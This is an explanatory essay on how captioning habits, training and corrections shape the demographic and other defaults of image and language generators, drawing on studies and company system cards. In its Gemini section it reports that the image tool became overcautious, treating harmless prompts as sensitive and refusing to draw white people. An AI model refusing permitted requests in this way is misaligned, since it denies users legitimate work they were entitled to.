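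*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an even sharper collapse. When prompts called for picking among equally likely options, models chose the same one more than 94% of the time. The paper attributes this to training models to follow instructions, whereas others had often blamed gaps in the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), however, found that training on example answers could leave a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the examples.

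### Part average, part ideal

People also use "normal" for what they think ought to happen. In an experiment by the psychologist Adam Bear and colleagues, people estimated that the average person watches 3.38 hours of television a day and that the ideal is 1.63. When asked for the first number that came to mind, they gave 2.87 on average, between the two. Bear and the philosopher Joshua Knobe have argued that people's idea of normality combines what usually happens with what should happen.

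Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues put the same kinds of question to GPT-4 in *Exploring Value Biases* (2024). For 24 of 36 topics, the first number it gave was on the ideal side of its own estimate of the average. But this is hardly evidence of anything, because most of those first numbers were close to 3, even for the number of calories a person eats in a day. The ideal was usually lower than the average and the average was usually above 3, so always answering 3 would have put someone on the ideal side for 26 topics, two more than GPT-4.

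A second experiment controlled both the average and the ideal. The researchers invented a hobby, "glubbing", and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. When the prompt described the hobby as healthy and gave higher grades to people who did more of it, the first number GPT-4 produced averaged 46.7. When less was better, it averaged 36.5. The number did not shift significantly when the grades were missing or random. The ideal affected GPT-4's choice of example, but its estimates of the average stayed accurate in every version.

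This is much better evidence, although the effect was far larger in one direction than the other. The prompts also included doctors' advice, so GPT-4 may have treated the question as a request for a sensible number of hours.

In a third experiment, GPT-4 rated descriptions of teachers, dogs, hospitals and other things for how average, how ideal and how prototypical they were. The prototype rating fell on the ideal side of the average rating for 39 of 46 descriptions. One of the three questions used for the prototype rating was whether something was a "good example", which invites a judgment of quality, but answers to the three questions agreed closely.

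A larger version of the study, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), covers 500 concepts and 15 models and reports the same drift. The drift was stronger in larger models and in those trained on preferences or instructions. The study does not settle where the ideals come from.

Unlike frequency, an ideal can move a model's default away from the majority. The models that made most of their American CEOs women can't have learned this from the number of women who run companies. They may have learned an ideal from text or raters, or their developers may have aimed for more women, and it is hard to tell which from outside the company. Gemini's and GPT's image generators lean toward opposite genders, which also suggests that developers' choices matter, though the generators' training pictures may also differ.

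### Why the causes don't add up to 100%

Even with perfect measurements, we could not always divide a default into one part for each cause, because one cause can multiply the effect of another. In the invented collection described earlier, 60% of the photographs show group A. Suppose that training then cubes the odds of group A. The exponent is also invented, and the example assumes that an image generator goes through a sharpening step like the one Zhang and colleagues derive for language models.

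| | Without sharpening | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mention rates | 60% | 77% |
| Unequal mention rates | 74% | 96% |

Both causes together raise A's share by 36 points, to 96%. Removing only the uneven captions would lower it by 19 points, to 77%, and removing only the sharpening would lower it by 22 points, to 74%. The two reductions add up to 41 points, more than the whole increase.

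Reporting bias also matters more when a later step sharpens the output. Here it adds 14 points without sharpening and 19 with it. A moderate imbalance in captions could therefore contribute substantially to a very strong default, but could not produce it alone.

### Changing the captions and keeping the pictures

Researchers could measure the effect of reporting bias directly by training several generators on the same pictures with different captions. The table uses the invented collection of 600 photographs of group A and 400 of group B, scaled up as needed for training. In each version, the captions name a group 230 times per thousand photographs, so every generator has the same number of chances to learn from a label.

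| Version | Captions naming A | Captions naming B | Predicted share of A for "a photo of a person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 23% | 23% | 60% |
| B named more often | 5% | 50% | 74% |
| A named more often | 35% | 5% | 51% |

Selection and filtering would be the same in all three versions, so differences between the generators' defaults would have to come from the captions. If the generator trained on the version with equal rates drew A more than 60% of the time, the excess would measure amplification. Adding preference training afterwards would show whether it widened the gaps between the versions.

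Seshadri and colleagues came close when they compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers with training pictures whose captions left out gender. But engineers whose captions give their gender may differ in other ways from those whose captions don't, so the pictures changed along with the captions. PHASE's results for age and skin tone have the same problem. Girrbach and colleagues' annotations would help with choosing the pictures, because they record who appears in each one regardless of what its caption mentions.

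The pictures could show objects instead of people. Güzelant and colleagues made 10,000 pictures of round objects with known fractions missing, and pictures of red and blue mugs in known proportions would be even easier to make. Training would be the expensive part, because the generators would have to be trained from scratch. A generator already trained on web data would start with the defaults it had learned there.

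## Can the omission be repaired in the training data?

Programs that gathered general knowledge from text in the 2000s and early 2010s had to work around reporting bias one sentence at a time. Gordon and Van Durme recommended looking for what writers take for granted, as in "Both my legs hurt", and for unmet expectations, as with the dropped glass that didn't break. A program can turn "I forgot the money to buy groceries" into the rule that people may use money to buy things, and "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" into the rule that people who crash their cars may be hurt.

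The rule that drivers may get hurt in crashes doesn't specify how often they do, which could be in one crash out of two or one out of fifty. Counting sentences won't provide that rate, because people don't write about every crash. Gordon and Van Durme suggested some ways to get better estimates. A program could count different wordings instead of repetitions, so that a song lyric copied all over the web would count once. Online workers could rate how common the extracted facts are. Software could also learn from video, which shows people blinking whether or not anyone would mention it.

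Gordon and Van Durme describe research at Oregon State University that uses omissions as evidence. Writers who call someone a Canadian citizen seldom add that the person was born in Canada, but they would probably mention a birth in Egypt, so a missing birthplace suggests Canada. Human listeners similarly infer that a banana is yellow when nobody mentions its colour, but a program must first learn which exceptions writers would mention.

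### Books for small children

Another idea was to find writers who leave less out. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) reports that English Wikipedia mentions cold fires 238 times and hot ones 173 times. Some of the mentions of cold fires may be titles, such as Dean Koontz's novel *Cold Fire*, which word counts don't separate from descriptions of fires. The paper proposes learning from books for young children, who don't yet know what adults leave unsaid.

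The researchers collected 496 books for children aged one to six and searched them for 4,245 simple facts, such as that alligators are green. The facts appeared about three times as often per sentence as in ordinary web text, and five times as often per word. They then trained BERT further on the books and had it fill in missing words. The accuracy of its first guess rose from 9.1% to 10.6% on one set of simple facts and from 32.7% to 37.4% on another, but fell slightly on a third. They call the overall gains modest.

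Children's books also introduce distortions. The original BERT completed "Bears ..." with fragments such as "Club". After training on children's books, it suggested "bite", "eat" and "walk", but also "sing" and "dance". The recordings of Chicago parents also showed that adults still mention the unusual when they talk to children.

### A classifier for what is there and a classifier for what people mention

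Misra and colleagues left the biased captions as they were and changed what a program learns from them. Take the word "yellow". The captions show whether people used it, but not whether the picture contains anything yellow, so the program has to treat that as a hidden fact. It learns in four steps:

1. One part of the program estimates *v*, the probability that the picture shows something yellow.
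2. Another part estimates how likely people are to write "yellow" if it is there (*r*₁) and if it isn't (*r*₀).
3. The program adds up the two cases to get *h*, the probability that the captions say "yellow".
4. It compares *h* with the actual captions and adjusts both parts to reduce the error.

The third step is the equation

*h* = *r*₁ × *v* + *r*₀ × (1 − *v*).

If a picture shows a banana and none of its captions include the word "yellow", an ordinary classifier learns that the banana probably isn't yellow. The two-part program can instead set *v* at 0.95, *r*₁ at 0.1 and *r*₀ at 0. Then *h* is 0.095, which fits the captions, and the program still treats the banana as almost certainly yellow. For a yellow scooter, which people do call yellow, *r*₁ would be much higher.

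The captions alone can't guarantee the right split between presence and mention, however, because *h* would be the same if *v* were 0.095 and *r*₁ were 1. Misra and colleagues make a sensible split more likely in two ways, but they can't rule out a wrong one. For the first half of training, they make the program assume that people mention everything they see. In the main version, the part that estimates presence also examines the picture region by region, while the part that estimates mentions uses the whole scene.

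The program was trained on about 80,000 COCO photographs and scored by mean average precision, which reaches 100 if a classifier ranks every picture that has a feature above every picture that lacks it.

| Task | Ordinary classifier | Two-part classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which of 1,000 common words the captions use | 34.0 | 36.3 |
| Detect which of 73 kinds of object are in the picture | 63.7 | 66.8 |

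A classifier trained on the objects that annotators had boxed scored 76.3 on the second task, so the two-part version closed about a quarter of the gap. The gain came from the split, because adding the same number of parameters without it didn't help. But on this task the program's estimate of what people would mention scored 66.5, almost as high as its estimate of what was there. Misra and colleagues point out that people usually mention large objects of these 73 kinds. The test also didn't cover colours, such as a banana's yellow, because COCO's boxes don't record them.

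On photographs from Flickr, the score for predicting users' tags roughly doubled, from 5.7 to 11.2. This was an improvement in predicting what people write, but nobody had checked what the photographs contained.

### Asking people for what they leave out

The more direct solution is to collect different captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath and colleagues had online workers describe 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, a caption collection used to train Molmo. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for position, number, absence and what happened before or after. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each type of information.

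| | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The photographs were the same each time, so their content can't explain the increases. The results also show that people can put these things into words when asked. COCO's 2% for time would probably have been higher if it had allowed descriptions of the past or future.

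The instructions mostly affected only what they asked for. LLaVA-1.5's and PixMo's instructions asked for numbers and positions, and captions with those became more common, while captions about time stayed at 1% or less. Negation was a partial exception, rising to 12% under PixMo's instructions even though they didn't ask for it.

Asking for longer captions reduced some omissions but not others. When the researchers used COCO's instructions on 50 of the photographs but required at least 50 words, the shares of captions with positions and numbers roughly doubled, to 20% and 50%. None of the captions contained negation or described time.

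Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect enough new captions to train a model. Instead, they trained LLaVA-1.5 13B further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in the captions written to their instructions. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same number of ordinary examples, 6.9% of which involved counting, raised it to 50.7%.

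The extra counting examples therefore raised the score by 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 test pictures. This gain is encouraging but small, and some of it could be due to chance. The extra examples came from TallyQA, an existing set of counting questions, not from captions written under the new instructions. The experiment supports including more counting in the training data, but it doesn't show whether the captions would have worked as well, and it didn't test negation or time.

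### Machines take over the captions

Kamath and colleagues paid workers $15 an hour. At that rate, writing new captions for two billion pictures would cost $500 million if each caption took a minute. Developers have machines write the captions instead, a practice called recaptioning.

OpenAI made recaptioning popular with its 2023 image generator DALL-E 3. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues list what web captions leave out, including the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, and ordinary colours and sizes. Their first captioning model, trained on web data, had the same "reluctance to describe details" as the people who wrote the captions. They therefore trained it further on a small set of long descriptions and used it to recaption the whole collection. One image's original text was an advertisement for a plumbing website, and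 its new caption described a white bathtub, three hanging lights and a potted plant.

Betker and colleagues then trained identical generators on the same pictures with different captions. The generators trained on machine captions produced pictures that matched their prompts better, especially when the prompts were long. However, they measured the match with CLIP, which is barely better than chance at telling left from right, so the score couldn't show whether recaptioning had fixed spatial language. DALL-E 3 remained unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". They blame the captioning model, which was unreliable at stating where things were. The people who wrote the original captions had given it few examples of how to describe position.

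Recaptioning images with long descriptions also makes a generator do worse with short prompts, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand prompts before passing them to DALL-E 3. The koala that appeared beside an Australian politician came from this kind of prompt revision.

Later work shows that both the instructions and the captioning model matter. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, argue that "every recaptioning policy injects bias". They kept one captioning model and changed only its instructions, from a plain request for detail to a request to write the way users write prompts. After the change, the first 64 words of the captions contained at least three more claims that a checking model judged true of the picture. They count claims about objects, attributes, relations, numbers, style, camera, lighting and written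 text, but have no category for absence or for events before and after the moment shown. Because their method starts from what a caption contains, it can detect false claims but can't directly measure omissions.

The instructions for *Lens* (2026), another image generator, forbid the captioning model from saying that a picture contains no visible text. This removes one of the few kinds of negation that a model would produce unprompted, though the rule is sensible, since the statement would be true of a huge number of pictures and useful for few of them. The instructions also ask for the most salient objects, their relationships and "possibly" how many there are of each. Asking for what is salient leaves the captioning model to choose what is worth mentioning, much as human writers do.

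Asking for more detailed captions can backfire if the captioning model gets the details wrong. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) found that accuracy and completeness in captions both help a generator match its prompts, but accuracy matters more. *NOBODY Was There* (2026) reports that vision-language models mention people who aren't in the picture far more often than human captions do. Training on nine public collections of human or machine preferences hardly changed this, but training on a collection made for the purpose brought 22 models closer to human captions. Recaptioning can therefore replace some omissions with invented details, so developers have to check for both.

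### Do machine captions treat groups equally?

Captions that mention the marked and unmarked groups at equal rates remove the distortion in a generator's defaults, so equal mention matters more than caption length. Machine-written captions could achieve this by naming both groups equally often or by naming neither.

*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) cites earlier findings that people are more likely to mention race when describing someone who isn't white, but it found no racial terms in the captions from five early captioning models. A generator trained on such captions would get undistorted proportions of each racial group, but it would never learn what racial terms mean. A newer model in the same study used racial terms in two captions and cultural terms in 12. For 10 of those 14 pictures, the human captions contained neither kind of term.

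By 2024, models were copying the human pattern. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared what models wrote about Black and white people in ten parallel scenes. The models often used "Black" and "African-American" in texts about Black people, but didn't call white people "white" or "Caucasian". They also used words such as "urban" and "ethnic" more for Black people. Some of the texts were stories, so the results may not hold for plain captions. But a developer who recaptioned a collection with such a model, without giving it instructions about race, could easily reproduce the uneven mention rates.

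Girrbach and colleagues have the material for a much larger test. They had a model describe the people detected in LAION-400M, and each person also has a label for apparent gender and race, so someone could count how often the descriptions name each group. The paper prints only four examples, which are too few to establish a pattern. Two people are described as "a woman" and two as "a person", although one of the latter two wears a white robe and headscarf of a kind that men wear.

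Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, come closest to isolating the effect of captions. They trained copies of an early Stable Diffusion on the same million pictures in the same order, and changed only the captions. They generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations, and report that the distribution of key terms in the captions strongly influenced the generators' biases, for example on gender. This is direct evidence that rewriting captions can change a default without changing the training pictures. It doesn't show how strong a default captions create on their own, because every copy started with what Stable Diffusion had already learned from web captions.

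They also found that generators trained only on dense captions followed prompts better but drew bland, similar pictures when the prompt was short. Mixing captions of different lengths avoided this loss of variety.

The mix of machine and original captions also affects who gets drawn. DALL-E 3 was trained on 95% machine captions and 5% original ones. In the invented collection of 600 photographs of group A and 400 of group B, the original captions name the group for 5% of A and 50% of B. If the machine captions name both groups equally often and are mixed with the originals in DALL-E 3's proportions, the formula gives these shares of A for "a photo of a person".

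| Machine captions that name the group | Predicted share of A |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 64% |
| All | 74% |

If the machine captions always name the group, the only bare captions left are the human ones, and A's share among them is still 74%, as it was before recaptioning. A real generator also learns from captions that don't match the prompt exactly, so the effect would probably be weaker, but the calculation is a good reason to leave the group out of some machine captions at random.

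Developers already have tools that could make training data mention race and gender at the same rate for every group. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes captions at three levels of detail and, for some pictures, structured annotations that list elements in separate fields. During training, the software drops optional fields at random. If apparent race or gender had such a field, and the captioning model filled it in for everyone, random dropping would affect all groups equally. The report's fields cover things like layout and lettering, so this would be a new use.

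Having a model write its own short captions is riskier, because short captions must leave things out and the model may omit what people omit. *Wan-Image* (2026) combines structured and natural-language captions with the raw web text, which would reintroduce some of the original omissions.

### Should captions name race and gender?

Equal mention rates are easy to recommend for objects such as mugs and bananas, but harder to recommend for people, because someone has to decide whether a caption should call a stranger white, Black, a man or a woman. There are good arguments for and against using these labels.

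The case for naming the default is that leaving it out isn't neutral. Balestri cites experiments in which listeners tended to think of men when they heard a generic masculine form, even after being told to interpret it generically. Scholars of race have likewise described whiteness as an unnamed norm that makes everyone else's identity visible. If captions call one person "a Black doctor" and another "a doctor", readers will learn to picture the second as white. On this view, writers who name race at all should write "a white doctor" too. If captions don't describe people as "white", a model also can't learn what the word means for people, or draw a white person on request as reliably as anyone else.

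A photograph doesn't show how someone identifies, which is the case against adding race and gender labels to captions. Girrbach and colleagues, who assigned such labels to study bias, call the practice potentially "ethically fraught" and share the labels only on request. Their two human annotators often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East or Southeast Asian. Their gender labels have no category for non-binary people. A captioning model that had to name everyone's race and gender would misdescribe many people without indicating any uncertainty.

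Grice's maxims also discourage naming whiteness in a single caption. A reader who sees "a white man reading a newspaper" will wonder why his race matters. That effect should fade if every caption of a white person names their race, because the word would no longer signal anything unusual, but the first writers to do this will sound odd.

A common compromise is to mention race or gender only when it is relevant. This is reasonable for a single caption, but across a whole collection it is close to what people already do. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* interprets its captions as the result of people treating white as the norm, so that race seems relevant to them mainly when someone isn't white. The rule would work only if writers also asked whether they would mention race if the person were white.

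What counts as relevant also depends on what the text is for. *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptions, which replace an image for someone who can't see it, from captions, which add information beside it. Alt text, which screen readers read aloud to blind people, is a description. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, require it to serve the same purpose as the image, but set no rule about race or gender. Sighted readers can see roughly what someone looks like, so leaving appearance out of every description gives blind readers less information. Kreiss and colleagues also found that models write better descriptions and captions when they have the surrounding text, which a recaptioning model working from the picture alone doesn't have.

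Alt text and training captions can follow different rules. Alt text describes a particular person to a reader, so the writer should use that person's own terms where they are known. Nobody needs to read a training caption, and a generator's defaults depend most on whether millions of captions mention traits at the same rate for every group. Developers could even out the rates by describing visible features, such as skin tone, hair and clothes, for everyone or for a random sample of people. This avoids guessing at identity, although lighting and make-up can cause a machine to misjudge skin tone.

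Telling a captioning model to name race only when it is confident would be a mistake. It would probably be more confident about some groups than others, so it would again mention race at uneven rates.

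## Can defaults be corrected in use, and which default should replace them?

Only a developer can retrain a generator on new captions, and retraining is expensive. Companies and outside researchers have therefore tried to correct defaults after training, by changing the prompt, how the generator produces images, or the number of images a user sees. Each correction depends on a guess about what people mean when they leave a detail out of a prompt. A user who types "a nurse" may not care whether the nurse is a man or a woman, or may assume the nurse is a woman.

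### Words the user didn't write

OpenAI gave a limited group access to its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022. *A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) cites a test in which 97% of DALL·E 2's pictures for prompts such as "CEO" looked white and male. That July, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. The system applied it when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". OpenAI reported that users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It didn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

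OpenAI didn't explain the technique, but a user, Andy Baio, worked it out the same day. According to Offert and Phan, Baio entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and DALL·E 2 drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that the system was adding such words to the end of some prompts, and that the generator had drawn them on the signs. Offert and Phan argue that "OpenAI did not fix the model but the user."

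Adding words to prompts can change who appears in the images without changing the model's default. Suppose a generator draws white people for 96% of prompts that don't name a group, and always draws whichever group a prompt names. To bring the share down to 60%, the system must add a word for some other group to 37.5% of these prompts. The remaining 62.5% still produce white people 96% of the time, and 0.625 × 0.96 = 0.6. The default returns in full whenever the software fails to detect that a prompt describes a person.

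With DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the additions openly by having ChatGPT rewrite prompts. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so the company told ChatGPT to describe people more diversely. Early versions overdid it and sometimes added people to scenes that had none. On OpenAI's own test of whether the rewriting behaved as intended, the new instructions raised the score only from 60.8 to 64.0. Having GPT-4 rewrite each prompt a second time raised it to 75.3, but OpenAI launched without that step, partly because it would have slowed the product.

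Rewriting can also introduce stereotypes, as with the koala beside the Australian politician. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the standing instructions that developers give the language model inside an image system. Removing those instructions weakened the gender associations in the system's internal version of a neutral prompt. But the instructions also help the system follow prompts, so the researchers replaced them instead. In their method, FairPro, the language model first identifies stereotypes that a prompt might trigger. It then writes new instructions to vary only what the user left open, so "a male art teacher" stays male but may be of any age or ethnicity.

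For prompts that gave only an occupation, FairPro reduced the average similarity between pictures from 0.871 to 0.744 in one system and from 0.895 to 0.856 in another. The second system's score on a general test of following prompts hardly changed. The similarity measure also responds to backgrounds and poses, so how much the people themselves varied is unclear from this measure alone, but the researchers separately report less demographic skew.

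### What Gemini assumed about silence

In February 2024, Google added pictures of people to its Gemini app and withdrew them about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Elon Musk was among the critics (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

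Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained what happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He says Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably wants to see a range. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The refusals were a separate fault, because the model had become too cautious and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning added hidden words to prompts or changed the model itself.

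Both companies assumed that users who left out a descriptor had no preference about it. That is reasonable for "someone walking a dog", but a user who types "a German soldier in 1943" leaves out "white" because the army and the date already imply it, just as people leave out "yellow" before "banana". A human illustrator would make that inference without noticing, but Gemini's correction had no step for making it.

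OpenAI later began to test for this. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which the people drawn should always have the expected race and sex. DALL·E 3 got them right 92% of the time and its successor, 4o image generation, 97%. If a user explicitly asks for something ahistorical, OpenAI wants the model to draw it. The addendum also reports results for open prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", with 20 attempts at each.

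| | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| People classified as white | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| People classified as male | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |

Variety and historical accuracy improved together, so a developer doesn't have to give up one for the other. But the last row shows large differences between prompts that the average doesn't reflect. If every prompt had a 79% chance of producing a man, about 99% of prompts would have produced both men and women within 20 attempts. Only 46% did, so many prompts must still have produced almost exclusively one gender.

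### What the companies publish now

Google resumed generating pictures of people later in 2024, at first for paying users. Google's *New in Gemini* put the responsibility for unwanted defaults partly on the user, who "remain[s] in control" and can ask for changes. More recently, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) emphasise accuracy, and both advertise "historically accurate scenes". Neither card reports a test of who appears when a prompt doesn't specify this, though the 2026 card refers readers to another model's card for more on safety.

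OpenAI wrote in the 2025 addendum that its data don't imply a single "correct" balance of race or gender, and that it wanted open prompts to eventually produce pictures suited to the user's location. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) report tests for harmful pictures but no longer include figures on demographic representation.

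The companies may still run such tests privately, but outsiders can't tell whether the 2025 improvement lasted. Balestri's January 2026 audit classified 96.9% of the faces from GPT Image 1.5 as white, compared with the 67% OpenAI had reported for the earlier model. The prompts and classification method differed, so the two figures don't prove that the default returned.

### Steering and fine-tuning

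A generator first converts a prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that guides the drawing. Steering changes these numbers and leaves the user's words alone. In a simple form, researchers subtract the embedding of "a man" from that of "a woman" and add part of the difference to the embedding of "a carpenter". The generator then draws female carpenters more often.

*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) tested a method of this kind on the generator FLUX, with 100 pictures per profession before and after steering. Without steering, the pictures of carpenters and judges were severely skewed by gender. Steering made them considerably more diverse, as did the rival methods tested. *FairImagen* (2025), which also edits embeddings, reports fairer results, but with moderately lower picture quality and a moderately weaker match between pictures and prompts.

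*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) keeps adjusting the embedding as the image forms from random noise, and uses CLIP to check progress. But CLIP may not reliably detect when a white default has gone, because it barely distinguished "White person" from "person" in the morphed-face experiment.

Steering can also have unintended effects, such as changing the background. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) therefore scores methods on balance, on whether other features of the picture stay the same, and on whether the generator still draws scenes without people as it did before.

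Fine-tuning changes the generator itself by training it further towards a chosen mix. The training has to grade pictures in batches, because no single picture of a female nurse is wrong. If the target is half men and nine out of ten nurses in a batch are women, the picture of the man gets a higher reward. That advantage shrinks as the batches become balanced.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) trains language models to produce answers in the proportions stated in the prompt. It describes its method as closest to those in which an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. It distinguishes this goal from restoring variety, which might produce more male nurses but not the right proportion. It also cites evidence that models' tendency to collapse onto one answer gets worse at every stage of training after the first.

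### Several answers, or a question

A language model that is given the same request in ten separate conversations can produce its most likely answer all ten times. If it generates all ten answers in one response, each can take the earlier ones into account. Troshin and Fokkens (2025) found in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* that generating answers together, or one at a time with the earlier answers visible, produced more variety than separate requests, at comparable quality.

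Zhang and colleagues' method of asking for a probability with each answer may add little to asking for a list of answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 67% of the possible answers to simple questions when it could list up to 20 and the prompt only asked for all of them. Coverage fell to 62% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 67% either way. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes another option, in which the model picks a plan at random and then writes an answer to fit it.

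An image system could use the same method by having its language model write four different descriptions of a nurse together before the generator draws any. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a mode that produces several pictures from one prompt, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this mode varies the people shown.

The system could also ask what the user wants. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes a program that keeps a list of guesses about the intended picture, with a confidence level for each. Given "a rabbit near a cat", it might ask what kind of rabbit. The program adds the answer to the prompt, updates its list, and looks for the next most uncertain detail.

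Under this design, the stronger a default is, the less likely the program is to check it. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, and a question with two equally likely answers has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the program assigns a 99% probability to a nurse being a woman, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so it will first ask about something less certain, such as the colour of the uniform. To avoid this, developers would have to list some features that the program should ask about, or vary, however confident it is.

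### How artists get around defaults

Users who want something other than the default have to find their own ways to get it. *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (de Groote and Riccio, 2026) reports on ten artists who each used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 to depict something they expected it to stereotype or censor. The artists thought aloud as they worked and could generate up to ten pictures.

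Some users tried saying what they didn't want. An artist who asked for a female AI researcher kept getting polished young white women, and adding "No white person", "No glasses" and "No pretty face" didn't remove those features. This resembles CLIP's trouble with negation.

Avoiding the word that triggered the default worked better. One artist wanted a realistic Japanese girl in a kimono, but the word "kimono" produced anime drawings, so she asked for "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" instead. The picture became realistic, though she thought the girl now looked Chinese or Vietnamese. Another artist expected the model to make southern Italy look like Tuscany, and avoided this by describing wind farms, distant mountains and humid heat.

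A third artist struggled to generate an image of a gay man wearing clothes. Setting the scene in a street didn't help, and neither did adding "fully clothed" to the prompt. The artist finally succeeded by setting the scene in the mountains.

Fixing one default sometimes exposed another. When the artist generating an image of an AI researcher added "Japanese" to the prompt, the sunny office became dark outside, which she linked to a stereotype about overwork. Another artist asked for a tired café owner and changed only the word describing her origin or hair. The "blonde" owner often smiled and posed anyway, while the "Gambian" and "Latin American" owners looked serious and busy. One artist avoided the word "prophet" for fear of getting a disrespectful caricature.

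The study had only ten participants, all using one generator through one website, and the researchers asked them to choose difficult subjects, so it can't show how common such failures are. It does show a burden on users that counting faces in pictures misses. Horn's division of labour works only if the longer expression reliably conveys the unusual case. With this generator, longer prompts often failed or brought in something unwanted, and the people who wanted an unusual picture did all the extra work.

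### Five possible targets

If a company changes a default, it has to replace it with another. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) lets the user choose the target, which can be equal shares, national or worldwide statistics, or the user's own mix. It then writes prompts for each group in those proportions. The paper doesn't claim that any target is correct, but stating one makes failure measurable, as the sum of the squared differences between the intended and actual shares. If the target is a third each of light, medium and dark skin, and the generator draws 70%, 25% and 5%, the error is 0.22. Across 36 prompts, the method shifted skin tones toward the chosen target.

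The table applies five candidate targets to three prompts.

| Target | "a nurse" | "a wedding" | "a German soldier in 1943" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | Mostly women; race depends on the country | Unclear until someone picks a place and year | Almost always a white man |
| User's country | Mostly women, who look like local nurses | A local wedding | Wrong unless the prompt overrides the location |
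| Equal shares | As many men as women | Every listed tradition equally often | Mostly ahistorical |
| Variety across requests | Women and some men | Different traditions and couples | Different ages, ranks and settings |
| Question to the user | Possible, but tiresome | Useful | Unnecessary for race or sex |

**The real distribution** is appealing because it seems neutral. A company whose images match reality doesn't have to decide which groups deserve more pictures, and anyone can check its output against statistics. This works for the German soldier in 1943 because the prompt gives a place and a date. The German army did have a regiment of Indian volunteers that year, but a generator that copied the true proportions would almost never draw one of them.

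A generator can't match the real distribution of couples for "a wedding" until someone specifies where and when. If it matched weddings worldwide, it would presumably show Asian couples most of the time. Few people who ask for realism have that in mind, but choosing American weddings of 2026 instead is a decision about whose reality to represent. For some prompts, there are no statistics to match. Nizam and Davis's system can look up the share of American doctors who are Asian, but for "a happy person" it finds no figures and falls back on equal shares.

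Matching real proportions also satisfies fewer people who want a single picture than always drawing the most common case does. Suppose that 90% of people who type "a nurse" are imagining a woman. A generator that always draws a woman will satisfy 90% of users. One that draws women 90% of the time will satisfy 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and one that draws women and men equally often will satisfy 50%. But always drawing a woman fails the same 10% of users every time, and nobody ever sees a male nurse. A case for realistic proportions therefore has to rest on how the pictures collectively affect people's expectations.

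Using **the user's country** as the default is closest to how language works, because listeners normally interpret words by local habits. "Potatoes", for example, means different things in different parts of the United States. Likewise, a user in Lagos who asks for an image of a wedding should not have to add "Nigerian". The main objection is that location is a poor guide to what someone wants, particularly for migrants and minorities, whom a national default can leave out as thoroughly as a worldwide one. Localising can also introduce stereotypes, as it did when prompt revision added snow and chalets to almost anything Swiss.

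**Equal shares** need no statistics and guarantee that every group on the list appears. They suit a stock-photo library or a set of classroom posters, which may be meant to show children that anyone can become a nurse. But applying them to the soldier would repeat Gemini's mistake. The result also depends on which groups are listed. White people get one picture in seven with FairFace's seven racial groups, but one in four with the four groups used in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*.

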